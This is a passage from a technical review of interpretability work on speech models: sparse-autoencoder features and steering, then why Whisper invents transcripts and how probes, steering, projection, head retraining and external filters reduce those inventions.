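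One model then captioned the top four clips for each feature, and another summarised the captions into a name. For 50 features, experts listened to the same clips and rated how well the names fitted, from 0 to 5. The average was 4.29, compared with 2.13 for names produced the same way for Qwen2-Audio's original neurons. These ratings show that the names describe the top clips well, but not whether the features respond to the named sound in other recordings. The researchers had also kept only the 5,000 features whose top clips were most alike, so the rating does not apply to a typical feature.

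Changing a feature's value while the model runs is a better test of whether the feature affects the model's answers. When Faisal and colleagues raised the values of features linked to happiness, 75% of answers about neutral speech changed to "happy", compared with 13% when they changed the model's original neurons. Shifting answers from "happy" to "angry" worked 47% of the time with features and 4% with neurons. They do not report whether the model's other answers got worse.

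Steering also works on models that generate speech. In *Interpreting and Steering a Text-to-Speech Language Model with Sparse Autoencoders*, Koriagin, Aparin and colleagues (2026) raised the probability of laughter in CosyVoice3's output from 0.02 to 0.79. CosyVoice3 processes text and speech in one sequence, so they could name some features from the surrounding text and others from one-second clips. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) uses sparse features to reduce invented transcripts, and *Represented but Ignored* uses them to study how audio-language models handle tone of voice.

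### When the vectors are not sparse

Aparin and colleagues also tried the autoencoder on EnCodec, a neural codec (a network that compresses audio into codes and rebuilds the sound from them). The autoencoder ended up with about as many working features as EnCodec's vectors have numbers. It found no larger set of sparse features, so they left EnCodec out of their analysis.

One explanation is that a codec has to preserve nearly every detail of the waveform, so most of its numbers may be in use all the time. But this was a single attempt on one layer, and others have had more success. *Learning Interpretable Features in Audio Latent Spaces via Sparse Autoencoders* (Paek, 2025) uses the method on EnCodec and another codec to study pitch, timbre and loudness. *Towards Interpretable Framework for Neural Audio Codecs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trains sparse autoencoders on a codec's individual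 frames to steer age, gender and accent. The failure may therefore reflect the training set-up or the kind of feature the researchers wanted.

### Are sparse features better than plain probes?

Sparse autoencoder features are probably no better than ordinary probes for detecting a known property. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on text models under difficult conditions, such as few examples or wrong labels. Sparse features did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary probes brought no consistent improvement.

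*Sparse Autoencoders Make Audio Foundation Models more Explainable* (2025) tested HuBERT, WavLM and two other encoders on recordings of 20 singers. Sparse features predicted properties such as pitch and loudness no better than the original vectors did, but the predictions needed fewer numbers. In the vowel test by Aparin and colleagues, one or two numbers from HuBERT's original vectors were also enough to recognise a vowel, so sparse features had no advantage in that test.

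A missing feature is also poor evidence that the model lacks the information. In *Analysis of Whisper Tiny Using Sparse Autoencoders*, an autoencoder with three times as many features as the encoder has dimensions failed to separate speakers by gender. But probes easily recover gender from a larger Whisper model, and in *AudioSAE*, 10 to 150 of the 6,144 features were enough to capture most of the information about gender or background noise.

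A more basic problem is that the features may not come from the speech model at all. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial vectors from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. An autoencoder with the BatchTopK rule explained 71% of the variation but recovered fewer than a tenth of the features, nearly all of them common. They also trained autoencoders on real text models while keeping the feature directions random, or nearly so. These autoencoders scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about as well at editing the model's answers.

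*AudioSAE* uses the same BatchTopK rule and has no such baseline. Its 70% recurrence rate for features in HuBERT's late layers is some evidence that they don't depend mainly on random starting directions. The evidence is much weaker for the early layers. Rare features, such as one for an unusual accent, are also the most likely to be missing.

A sparse autoencoder spares researchers from deciding in advance what to look for. To train a probe for the start of speech, someone must think of that property and label examples, whereas the autoencoder found it in unlabelled sound. Once a feature suggests a property, researchers can label new recordings and train an ordinary probe to check whether the activations encode it.

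## Why Whisper writes words nobody said

Whisper's transcripts sometimes contain hallucinations: fluent text, including whole sentences, that corresponds to nothing in the recording. An ordinary mishearing, such as "orchestra violence" for "orchestra violins", still resembles the sound, so someone reading the transcript can often guess what the speaker meant, but an invented sentence gives the reader no such clue.

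### Three kinds of invented text

Whisper can write text for a recording with no speech at all, such as "Thanks for watching" for the hum of a fan. It can transcribe real speech correctly and then add a sentence nobody said. It can also get stuck in a loop and write the same words dozens or hundreds of times, even if the speaker said them only once or never.

With no spoken words to divide by, the word error rate is undefined for speech-free audio, so researchers report a hallucination rate instead:

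$$\text{HR} = \frac{\text{speech-free clips for which the recogniser writes text}}{\text{all speech-free clips}}$$

Calculating word error rate over all the clips in a test together avoids dividing by zero when a clip is silent, but it hides the invented words. Suppose a recogniser correctly transcribes 99 clips containing 1,000 words in total and writes "thanks for watching" for one silent clip. Its pooled word error rate is 0.3%, although it failed on the only silent clip.

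Word error rate also misses many invented words within real speech. In *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had people mark invented words in transcripts of company earnings calls. Some of these transcripts had a word error rate of only 6.25%, or one error in 16 words.

### Invented sentences in interviews

The best-known study of words that Whisper invents during speech is now mainly of historical interest. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's hosted Whisper service on interviews with people with aphasia and a control group. Aphasia is a language disorder, often caused by a stroke, that makes it harder for people to express themselves. The study split almost 40 hours of audio from 437 people into 13,140 segments of about one sentence each, and ran every segment through Whisper in both April and May 2023.

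The text Whisper invented tended to change between runs. When a speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter", one transcript added a sentence about softened butter in a mixing bowl, and the other described dipping sticks in egg wash. The researchers therefore looked for segments whose two transcripts differed by several tokens and contained more text than the human transcript, then checked them by hand.

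They confirmed invented text in 187 segments (1.4%) and in 312 of about 26,280 transcripts (1.2%). Both rates are probably too low, because the method misses any invention that was the same in both runs.

Koenecke and colleagues classified 38% of the 312 transcripts as potentially harmful. Of the 312, 19% contained violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes; 13% contained made-up names, relationships or health conditions; and 8% contained false authority, such as thanking viewers or giving a website address. In one transcript, Whisper added a "blood-soaked stroller" to a story about the fire department rescuing a cat.

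Whisper invented text for 1.7% of segments from people with aphasia and 1.2% from the control group. The gap remained when the researchers matched the groups by age, education and other traits. They suspected that it came from pauses, which took up 41% of the audio from people with aphasia and 15% from the control group.

Pauses probably explain only part of the gap. In the study's regression, raising their share from 15% to 41% multiplies the odds of an invention by about 1.3. Within each group, segments with inventions had only slightly more pausing than the rest (42.4% against 40.6% with aphasia, and 16.2% against 15.4% without). Segments from people with aphasia were also twice as long on average, and the regression did not include duration.

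In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) give stronger, experimental evidence that stretches without speech can cause Whisper to invent words. They took 80 recordings that Whisper large-v3 had transcribed correctly and added other sounds before the speech, after it, or both. A loop or a known stock phrase appeared in 0.3% of the transcripts with one second of added sound, 11.9% with ten seconds and 44.5% with thirty. The longest additions also pushed recordings past Whisper's 30-second window, which may account for some of the rise. Adding silence had nearly as large an effect as adding other sounds.

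OpenAI's service had improved by December 2023, when it invented words for only 12 of the 187 segments. Chance can hardly explain the drop, since about 80% of the segments that went wrong in one earlier run also went wrong in the other. Services from five competing companies invented nothing for the same 187 segments, and Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI. But they had chosen those segments because Whisper failed on them, and other recognisers may fail on different recordings.

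### A small stock of phrases

Barański and colleagues ran Whisper large-v3 on 301,317 clips without speech, mostly from collections of everyday sounds. They removed clips labeled as voices or music and did not count outputs with only punctuation. Whisper still wrote text for 40.3% of the clips, and a few phrases made up much of that text.

| Output | Share of all hallucinated transcripts |
|---|---|
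| "thank you" | 24.8% |
| "thanks for watching" | 10.3% |
| "so" | 3.8% |
| "thank you for watching" | 2.6% |
| "i'm not sure what i'm doing here" | 0.5% |
| "subtitles by the amara org community" | 0.5% |

Whisper produced 41,231 different outputs, but the 1,270 that occurred more than once made up 67% of the total. The particular sound had little influence on the words. When the researchers cut or extended 200 clips to new lengths, at most 31% of the invented texts matched the text for the original clip. Whisper wrote something for 52% of the one-second versions, 12% of the ten-second versions and 62% of the thirty-second versions.

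### Where the words come from

The phrases sound like ones from online videos, and Whisper learned from audio and transcripts on the web. Radford and colleagues cut the recordings into 30-second segments and paired each with the transcript text timed to it. When they inspected sources with high error rates, they found many transcripts that were incomplete or misaligned with the audio. If the caption "Thanks for watching" appears over closing music, training on that pair makes Whisper more likely to output those words when similar music plays.

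This is an inference from the wording of the phrases, but it is hard to see where else a subtitle credit could come from. The developers did train Whisper to output the no-speech token for segments without speech, but they used only a sample of those segments.

The decoder's design adds to the problem. It assigns a transcript $y$ of the recording $x$ the probability

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_t p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

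where $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $y_t$. When the sound contains almost no evidence about words, each factor is close to $p(y_t \mid y_{<t})$, the probability of the token given only the earlier text. The decoder then works like an ordinary language model and continues with whatever usually comes next. After "thanks for", that is very often "watching".

In 2022, Radford and colleagues listed repetition loops and transcripts unrelated to the audio among Whisper's limitations. Larger models confused similar-sounding words less often, but the loops and unrelated transcripts were harder to reduce.

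### How a confident invention passes the filter

Whisper's software has a filter for silence. The decoder gives the no-speech token a probability, $p_{\text{ns}}$, but Radford and colleagues found that this number could not identify silence reliably by itself. They combined it with the average log-probability of the $K$ tokens in the transcript:

$$\ell = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=1}^{K}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

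The software discards the text only if both conditions hold:

$$p_{\text{ns}} > 0.6 \quad \text{and} \quad \ell < -1$$

An average log probability of −1 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 37%. Requiring both conditions makes Whisper less likely to discard real speech, but it also lets through invented text to which Whisper assigned a high probability.

Suppose the decoder gives traffic noise a no-speech probability of 0.85, then writes "Thanks for watching" with probabilities of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7 for the three words. If each word is one token, the average log-probability is (−0.51 − 0.22 − 0.36) / 3 = −0.36. This is above the cutoff of −1, so the software keeps the text despite the high no-speech probability.

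The table compares this clip with two other made-up cases and with real speech. The values for real speech come from *Create transcription*, the reference page for OpenAI's transcription service.

| Recording | No-speech probability | Average log-probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real speech | 0.01 | −0.29 | Kept |
| Traffic noise, confident invention | 0.85 | −0.36 | Kept |
| Traffic noise, hesitant invention | 0.85 | −1.40 | Discarded |
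| Music that resembles speech | 0.30 | −1.40 | Kept |

OpenAI's page gives the no-speech limit as 1.0 instead of 0.6. No probability can exceed 1, so a programmer who followed the page literally would never discard anything. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) points out that vLLM, which companies use to run models for many users, lacks the filter altogether because it offers neither of the two thresholds.

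### Why published rates differ

Researchers have measured very different hallucination rates for the same model, depending on how they count hallucinations. Four examples, all for Whisper large-v3 on UrbanSound8K (about 8,700 clips of city sounds), come from *AURA* (2026), *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, and *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026).

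| Study | What counts as a hallucination | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| *AURA* | Raw output | 98.0% |
| *AURA* | Output after text normalisation | 89.2% |
| *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation* | Clip passes the two-part filter | 95.2% |
| Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala | Text remains after no-speech filtering | 76.1% |

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala appear to discard text whenever the no-speech probability exceeds 0.6, however confident the decoder is. For Whisper small, they report that text from 12.3% of clips passes this filter, compared with 67.0% in the study that used the two-part filter. If the studies differ only in this rule, more than half of all clips passed the two-part filter only because the decoder was confident.

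The measured hallucination rate also depends heavily on whether punctuation counts as a hallucination. When Zolkepli ran large-v3 without the filter on 42 clips of faint background noise, the model produced output for every clip, but only 61.9% of the outputs contained words. A hallucination rate therefore means little without the counting rule, the filter settings and the type of sound.

### Loops and cross-attention

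Loops can start when a speaker repeats a word, switches languages or is hard to hear. Glazer and colleagues saw Whisper write "hey" hundreds of times for a speaker who said it ten times. To find the cause, they collected 102 English and Japanese recordings that tend to produce loops in Whisper large-v3. They then ablated self-attention, cross-attention or the feed-forward network in one decoder layer at a time, or patched in that component's activations from a clean recording.

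Only changes to cross-attention, which brings in information from the encoder's frames, reduced the loops. Patching it in layer 23 fixed 76% of the recordings, and patching it in layer 18 fixed another 13%. Layer 18's own success rate may be much higher, because the 13% excludes recordings that layer 23 also fixed.

This helps explain why a single attention head in layer 18, head 13, could suppress repetition by 78.1%. If this is a share of the recordings, the overlap with layer 23 must be large:

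$$76\% + 78\% - 89\% = 65\%$$

About two thirds of the recordings would then respond to either change. But the 78.1% may measure something else, because no whole number of recordings out of 102 gives that percentage (79 would be 77.5% and 80 would be 78.4%). It could come from a subset of the recordings or be how much repetition fell.

Glazer and colleagues suggest that a loop starts when the decoder stops using the audio and continues from its own text. In one example, the cross-attention output in layer 18 started strong and then faded, while the self-attention output stayed high. They chose the layers and the head using the same 102 recordings they report success on, so their results may be too optimistic. Even when a loop is stopped, the remaining words may still be wrong.

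The location may be specific to large-v3. Whisper large-v3-turbo has four decoder layers, so it has no layer 18 or 23, yet it loops more. Zolkepli tested both models on clips in which a sound unit occurred a known number of times. At the 95th percentile of clips, turbo wrote 18 times as many repetitions as the recording contained, while large-v3 showed no such excess. Zolkepli ran the tests without one of Whisper's standard safeguards, which decodes a segment again with more randomness if its text is so repetitive that it compresses by a factor of more than 2.4.

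### Newer recognisers

Other companies' speech recognisers also invent text. *HALAS* covers seven models that were among the most accurate in June 2025. It uses 3,611 recordings on which the models disagreed strongly, so the rates are far higher than in ordinary use. Annotators found invented text in 23.8% of transcripts from Whisper large-v3, 33.6% from Nvidia's Canary-1B and 33.7% from Nvidia's Parakeet. The most common inventions were short, such as "you", "okay" and "thank you".

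Noise without speech also still causes hallucinations. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a study of whispered speech, measured hallucination rates on such noise of 25.2% for Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR and 29.3% for FunASR, although the researchers may have trained these models further before testing them. For real speech, *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) reports low rates for Qwen2-Audio and a small Voxtral model on VoxPopuli, a collection of parliamentary speeches, but up to 20% on noisier telephone calls.

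*HalluAudio* (2026) gives the answers of eleven audio-language models asked what the speaker said in a recording with no intelligible speech. GPT-4o-Audio-Preview described a crisis in higher education, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a sentence about a movie. Qwen2-Audio answered "Kids are talking by the door", the same stock phrase its decoder writes when it receives the output of early encoder layers. One recording can't show how often this happens, but it does show that models other than Whisper also invent speech. Comparable measurements for the latest commercial systems, such as OpenAI's gpt-transcribe and Mistral's Voxtral 3, are hard to find.

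### Medical and legal transcripts

Whisper remains widely used: Zolkepli counted about 4.6 million downloads of large-v3 a month in 2026, against 568,000 for its nearest open rival. In an Associated Press investigation carried by Fortune in October 2024, more than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers described Whisper making up passages of text. The investigation also covered Whisper's use in hospitals.

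Even a low rate per sentence matters in a long conversation. If each segment has a 1.2% chance of containing an invention, and the segments are independent, the chance of at least one in a medical visit with 100 segments is

$$1 - 0.988^{100} \approx 70\%$$

The 1.2% figure comes from the service as it was in spring 2023, so the current risk may be much lower. Many invented passages would also be harmless.

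Koenecke and colleagues warn that an automated medical note could list drugs that nobody prescribed, and that invented violence in the transcript of a trial or prison call could count against a defendant. They add that software may rank job candidates by their interview transcripts, which could put people with speech impairments at a disadvantage. The study did not track how transcripts were used in clinics, courts or companies, so these are only possible harms.

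There is much more evidence that Whisper invents text than that this text has caused injury or injustice, partly because the inventions are hard to notice. A false sentence in a medical note can look as plausible as a true one, and if the clinic has deleted the recording, nobody can check what the patient said.

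## Detecting and suppressing invented transcripts from inside the model

When nobody can check a transcript against the recording later, the best time to catch an invented sentence is while Whisper is generating it. Whisper's own scores detect invented text poorly. In *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on three of these scores: the average log-probability, the no-speech probability and how well the text compresses. On real speech with human labels, its F1 score for detecting transcripts with invented words was only 23.6%. The decoder's internal vectors are more informative, and researchers have tried both reading and changing them.

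### Probing the decoder for bad transcripts

Glazer and colleagues trained linear probes on the residual stream of Whisper large-v3's decoder to distinguish error-free transcripts from those with the highest word error rates. They used the last position, where the decoder ends the transcript. The best accuracy was 93.4% on LibriSpeech and 88.1% on Common Voice, a collection of sentences read by volunteers, both at layer 22 of 32. For Qwen2-Audio, the best accuracies were 70.2% and 83.6%.

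The researchers call the bad transcripts hallucinations, but they chose them by word error rate alone, so the probe detects poor transcripts in general. Because Whisper gets only about 2% of the words wrong on LibriSpeech's clean test set, many of the 200 worst transcripts probably contain mishearings or missing words instead of invented sentences.

The sample counts are also inconsistent. The paper describes 150 good and 200 bad transcripts as a set of 400, with 30% held out for testing, which would give either 105 or 120 test examples. Most of the accuracies in the appendix fit a test set of 90 (84 right out of 90 is 93.3%), which is the size expected if there were 150 transcripts of each kind. With 90 examples, the margin of error is about ±5 percentage points. The choice of layer matters less, since every listed layer from 10 upwards scored between 88% and 93%.

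A second probe separated speech from other sounds. Glazer and colleagues used 400 speech recordings and 400 clips of noise, music and everyday sounds, favouring clips that Whisper had transcribed as coherent words. The probe was 100% accurate from layer 10 to layer 28. So the decoder's vectors distinguish speech from other sounds even when Whisper goes on to transcribe those sounds as speech.

A perfect score on this test is easier to reach than it sounds. The speech came from collections of sentences read aloud and the other sounds came from different collections, so the probe could have used differences in recording quality. It could also have used differences between the transcripts, because it was given the decoder's state after the transcript was complete, and that state is different after "thank you" than after a long audiobook sentence. A harder test would include recordings of people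 saying "thank you" and clips with a few words in a long stretch of noise.

### Invented words within real speech

*HALAS*, the collection of earnings calls in which Barański and colleagues had people mark invented words, provides a more realistic test. They used these labels to train the same type of probe as the layer 22 one, but on layer 21 (possibly the same layer, counted from zero). On the test recordings, it found 49% of the transcripts with invented words, and 58% of the transcripts it flagged contained them, giving an F1 score of 53.1%. Combining layers 2, 13 and 23 raised F1 to 56.1%.

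The single-layer probe was 87.1% accurate, close to what Glazer and colleagues report for Common Voice, but here that figure is weak evidence that the probe detects invented text. The published scores imply that only about 15% of the test transcripts contained any, so a detector that never flagged a transcript would be about 85% accurate.

Jasiński and colleagues did better with a small recurrent network that uses the decoder's vectors for the whole transcript instead of only the last one. On the test recordings, it detected two thirds of the transcripts that contained invented text, and 58% of its flags were correct, for an F1 of 62.1%. The paper's text gives 65.5%, but that figure matches the cross-validation result. The signal was strongest in the decoder's middle layers and weaker in the first six and last five.

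Adding text features raised F1 to 68.3%, but most of those features compare Whisper's output with a correct transcript, which a clinic would not have. Text features that need no correct transcript reached only 37.7% alone. About 12% of the inventions were not caught by any detector in the study, and nearly all of these were single words such as "was" or "the". Such a word can be harmless, but an invented "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

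### Steering with a difference of means

A detector can only flag a bad transcript. Steering tries to prevent it by adding a chosen direction to the model's vectors while the model runs. The simplest way to find a direction, which researchers first used on text models, is to compare averages. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* applies it to Whisper's encoder. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be a set of speech-free clips that lead to invented text and $\mathcal{N}$ a set that does not, and let $h^{(i)}$ be the average of clip $i$'s frames at one layer. The steering vector is

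$$v = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{N}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{N}} h^{(i)} - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{H}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{H}} h^{(i)}$$

and the software adds it to every frame $t$ of a new recording:

$$\tilde{h}_t = h_t + \alpha v$$

Suppose each frame had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 2) for the clips in $\mathcal{N}$ and (5, 2) for those in $\mathcal{H}$. Then $v$ is (−2, 0). With $\alpha = 1$, a frame at (6, 4) moves to (4, 4), which is still an ordinary value. With $\alpha = 8$, it moves to (−10, 4), far from any value the later layers received in training. The shift also applies to frames with real speech, so a larger $\alpha$ can suppress more invented text but also cause more errors in words that were actually spoken.

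This plain version hardly worked on large-v3. Steering the last encoder layer with $\alpha = 2$ lowered the hallucination rate on 26,963 speech-free clips from 86.88% to 82.37%, but it nearly doubled the word error rate on LibriSpeech's clean test set, from 2.11% to 4.11%.

### Steering a few sparse features

*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* reports much larger reductions from changing a few features of a sparse autoencoder. The method has four steps:

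1. Convert the encoder's vectors for many speech-free clips into feature values.
2. Train a linear classifier on those values to predict which clips lead to invented text. Each feature $j$ gets a weight $\beta_j$, which is positive if the feature goes with inventions.
3. Keep the $k$ features with the largest weights, positive or negative, and set $s_j = -\text{sign}(\beta_j)$ for these and $s_j = 0$ for all others.
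4. For each new frame, shift the chosen features and rebuild the encoder's vector from the result:

$$z'_j = z_j + \alpha\, s_j\, \bar{z}_j$$

Here $z_j$ is the feature's value in the frame and $\bar{z}_j$ is its average over a reference set. If a feature that correlates with invented transcripts averages 0.4 and $\alpha$ is 3, the software subtracts 1.2 from it in every frame.

In Whisper small, changing 25 of 6,144 features at the last encoder layer lowered the rate from 72.63% to 14.11%. In large-v3, changing ten features at each of two layers lowered it from 86.88% to 27.33%. Part of the large-v3 drop came from the autoencoder itself, since passing the model's vectors through it without steering lowered the rate to 78.73% on average across layers.

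English transcription became moderately worse. Large-v3's word error rate rose from 2.11% to 3.70% on LibriSpeech's clean test set and from 4.02% to 7.58% on the harder one. Chinese transcription became almost unusable, which a test on English alone would have missed. The character error rate rose from about 10% to between 60% and 66% for large-v3, and to between 79% and 93% for Whisper small. The researchers suspect that the autoencoder distorts Chinese because its training data contained no Chinese speech.

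The researchers conclude that the encoder's vectors already reflect the problem before the decoder writes anything. Their classifiers support this, predicting moderately well from the encoder alone which clips would lead to invented text. But the success of steering does not show that the encoder causes the inventions. The decoder depends on the encoder's output, so changing that output can stop the decoder from writing text even if the fault lies in the decoder.

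The safe range of $\alpha$ can be narrow, as an earlier experiment in *AudioSAE* shows. Aparin and colleagues changed 100 features in Whisper's last encoder layer and measured the share of speech-free clips with a no-speech probability below 0.5. With $\alpha = 1$, the share fell from 0.37 to 0.11, and the word error rate rose from 5.1% to 5.5%. With $\alpha = 3$, the share fell almost to zero, but the word error rate reached 98.4%.

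### Projecting the decoder away from invention

Unlike steering, which shifts every vector by the same amount, projection removes each vector's component along certain directions. In the two-number example, removing the first direction would turn both (6, 4) and (1, 4) into (0, 4). Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala apply projection in the decoder, with the same operation that Liu and colleagues used to delete speaker directions.

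They ran Whisper on 1,200 clips of environmental sounds and sorted them into those for which it wrote text and those it correctly rejected. They then paired clips from the two groups and subtracted their decoder vectors at one layer, which gives a matrix of differences with one row per pair:

$$\Delta = \begin{bmatrix} h_1^{\text{text}} - h_1^{\text{empty}} \\ \vdots \\ h_n^{\text{text}} - h_n^{\text{empty}} \end{bmatrix} = U \Sigma V^\top$$

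The right-hand side is a singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which the differences are largest. The first $r$ of these become the rows of a matrix $B$. If the differences mostly point the same way, the first direction is close to the difference of means. The pairs are arbitrary, however, so some directions may instead reflect the difference between, say, a rooster and rain. During transcription, the software changes each decoder vector at that layer to

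$$\tilde{h} = h - \alpha\,(h B^\top) B$$

For large-v3, tests on the 1,200 clips and a separate set of speech recordings favoured layer 28, four directions and $\alpha = 1$.

Applying the projection to every recording damages transcripts of real speech, so the researchers added a gate. Whisper first transcribes the recording normally. If the no-speech probability is below 0.05, the software keeps that transcript. Otherwise, it runs the decoder again with the projection and discards the text if the new no-speech probability exceeds 0.6. Suppose a fan's hum initially gets a no-speech probability of 0.3. Whisper's filter would let the text through, but if the projection raises the probability to 0.9, the software returns an empty transcript.

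Across three Whisper models and three sound collections, the average hallucination rate fell from 31.31% to 3.74% with the gate and to 2.44% with the projection always on. One of the nine starting values may be wrong, because the table lists 21.35% for both Whisper small and large-v3 on the same collection. The reductions are large in all nine cases, so an error there would hardly change the conclusion.

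How much real speech the gate rejects depends on the model. With Whisper large-v3, it rejected 2.86% of the recordings in LibriSpeech's clean test set and 1.40% in the harder one. With Whisper medium, it rejected 4.07% and 9.97%. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest flagging rejected recordings for review instead of deleting the text. That would preserve transcripts of real speech, but somebody would have to listen to the flagged recordings.

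### Retraining a few attention heads

Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025), in *Calm-Whisper*, change some of the model's parameters, which steering and projection do not. They first switched off the decoder's self-attention heads one head number at a time, from 0 to 19, across every layer, and measured how often large-v3 still wrote anything for the clips in UrbanSound8K. Switching off head 1 lowered the rate from 99.97% by more than 30 percentage points. Switching off heads 1, 6 and 11 together lowered it to 24.10%, but raised the word error rate on LibriSpeech's clean test set from 2.12% to 3.57%.

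The team therefore kept these heads and retrained them on 105 hours of noise and music, pairing each clip with an empty transcript and leaving all other parameters fixed. After five passes through the data, the rate was 15.51%, and the word error rate had risen by only 0.07 percentage points on the clean test set and 0.06 on the harder one. When they retrained the whole decoder on the same data for three passes, the model stopped writing text for noise but also got every word of real speech wrong.

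The three "crazy heads" that Wang and colleagues describe are 96 separate heads, because each number refers to one head in each of the 32 layers of large-v3's decoder. Heads with the same number in different layers have no particular connection, so a search over individual heads might find a smaller or better set. The team also chose the heads and the number of passes using the same recordings on which they report success, so the results may be somewhat worse on new sounds.

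Zolkepli found that retraining only the attention layers did little to stop invented transcripts. He trained 66 versions of large-v3, some with small corrections to the weights and others with full retraining. Among the versions trained on his full data set, those with corrections only to the attention layers still wrote words for 76 to 91% of 4,421 real clips without speech. Correcting the feed-forward networks as well lowered this to between 24 and 81%. The two studies are hard to reconcile exactly, because Zolkepli's training data also contained speech, while Wang and colleagues trained only on sounds that should produce no transcript.

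A model can learn to output nothing without learning to recognise when no one is speaking. Zolkepli tested this with speech-free sounds and with a synthetic voice reading phrases that Whisper often invents, such as "thank you for watching". The original large-v3 wrote words for 89.9% of the speech-free sounds and recovered 69.8% of the spoken phrases. A version of Whisper that other developers had tuned for Malay, partly on noise, wrote words for only 9.3% of the speech-free sounds, but it recovered just 41.1% of the spoken phrases.

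To fix this, he added recordings of the spoken phrases to the training data, so that the model learns to transcribe "thank you for watching" when a person says it. He compared 33 pairs of models trained with and without these recordings. Adding them reduced invented words in 31 pairs and improved the recovery of spoken phrases in 32. The best model wrote words for 47.8% of the real clips without speech, down from 99.9%, and recovered 82.7% of the spoken phrases. But it did worse in other languages, and the average character error rate across 58 languages rose from 30.5% to 39.8%.

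### Comparison with filters outside the model

The simplest remedies leave Whisper unchanged. A voice activity detector, which is a separate program, finds the stretches of audio with speech and passes only those to Whisper. A phrase filter deletes phrases that Whisper is known to invent from the finished transcript.

A phrase filter has to avoid deleting what people really say. Barański and colleagues built theirs from phrases that Whisper had invented more than four times and to which a simple language model assigned a low probability in English. Their list includes "Thanks for watching" but leaves out "Thank you", the phrase Whisper invented most often.

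On speech with other sounds added before or after it, Whisper's word error rate was 104.8% without any remedy. Removing loops and listed phrases lowered it to 17.1%, using the voice activity detector Silero lowered it to 8.0%, and combining these remedies lowered it to 6.5%. An older detector, WebRTC, lowered it only to 68.3%, so the choice of detector matters.

The table compares remedies applied inside Whisper large-v3 with remedies applied outside it. The word error rates and the share of real speech rejected come from LibriSpeech's clean and harder test sets.

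| Remedy | What counts as an invention | Hallucination rate | Word error rate, clean | Word error rate, harder | Real speech rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase filter | Text left after no-speech filtering | 47.2% → 44.1% | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Voice activity detector (WhisperX) | Text left after no-speech filtering | 47.2% → 5.2% | 4.06% → 2.67% | 5.87% → 4.74% | 0%, 0% |
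| Projection with gate | Text left after no-speech filtering | 47.2% → 4.1% | 4.06% → 6.17% | 5.87% → 6.57% | 2.86%, 1.40% |
| Projection always on | Text left after no-speech filtering | 47.2% → 0.9% | 4.06% → 12.95% | 5.87% → 13.13% | 10.50%, 11.47% |
| Three head numbers switched off | Any text | 99.97% → 24.1% | 2.12% → 3.57% | 4.07% → 5.98% | Not reported |
| Three head numbers retrained | Any text | 99.97% → 15.5% | 2.12% → 2.19% | 4.07% → 4.13% | Not reported |
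| Plain steering | Clip passes the two-part filter | 86.9% → 82.4% | 2.11% → 4.11% | 4.02% → 6.73% | Not reported |
| Sparse-feature steering | Clip passes the two-part filter | 86.9% → 27.3% | 2.11% → 3.70% | 4.02% → 7.58% | Not reported |

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala tested the methods in the first four rows on the same sounds, so these rows are comparable. The voice activity detector looks like the best choice among them. It let through about one percentage point more inventions than the gated projection, but it rejected no real speech and came with a lower word error rate. WhisperX also divides recordings differently, which may explain some of the improvement in accuracy.

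Detectors also make mistakes. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which a version of Silero correctly classified only 61% of a collection of environmental sounds. Phrase filters help most when a detector has already found no speech in a clip. In Zolkepli's tests, 53.6% of large-v3's output for such clips exactly matched known invented phrases.

The other rows cannot be ranked against these because the studies count different outputs as inventions. Suppose Whisper writes "so" for the sound of a passing car, with a no-speech probability of 0.7 and an average log-probability of −0.4. This is an invention if any text counts. It also counts under the two-part filter, which keeps the text because the decoder was confident. It does not count if a no-speech probability above 0.6 is enough to discard the text.

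Both 2026 studies nevertheless compare their results with the 15.51% from *Calm-Whisper*. The gated projection reached 2.74% on UrbanSound8K, but much of the gap could come from different counting rules. *Calm-Whisper* counted all text, including any that a filter would discard. The gated projection works by raising the no-speech probability, so the decoder may still write text that the filter then discards. The original large-v3 scores 99.97% on these clips under *Calm-Whisper*'s rule and 76.08% under the rule used for the gated projection.

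The rule also affects which remedy works in practice. vLLM, the software for running models, lacks Whisper's filter, so it would return the text however high the projection raised the no-speech probability. A retrained model doesn't need the filter, and a voice activity detector can run before any recogniser. A fair comparison would run every remedy on the same sounds, with and without the filter, and count the words that reach the user.

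### Real conversations, unusual speech and newer models

The tests of steering, projection and retrained heads all measure invented text on clips without speech. An invented sentence in a recording of someone talking is more dangerous, and the gated projection is poorly suited to that case. Clear speech gives a no-speech probability near zero, so the gate stays closed. If it did open, the filter could only discard the whole segment, including the words the person said.

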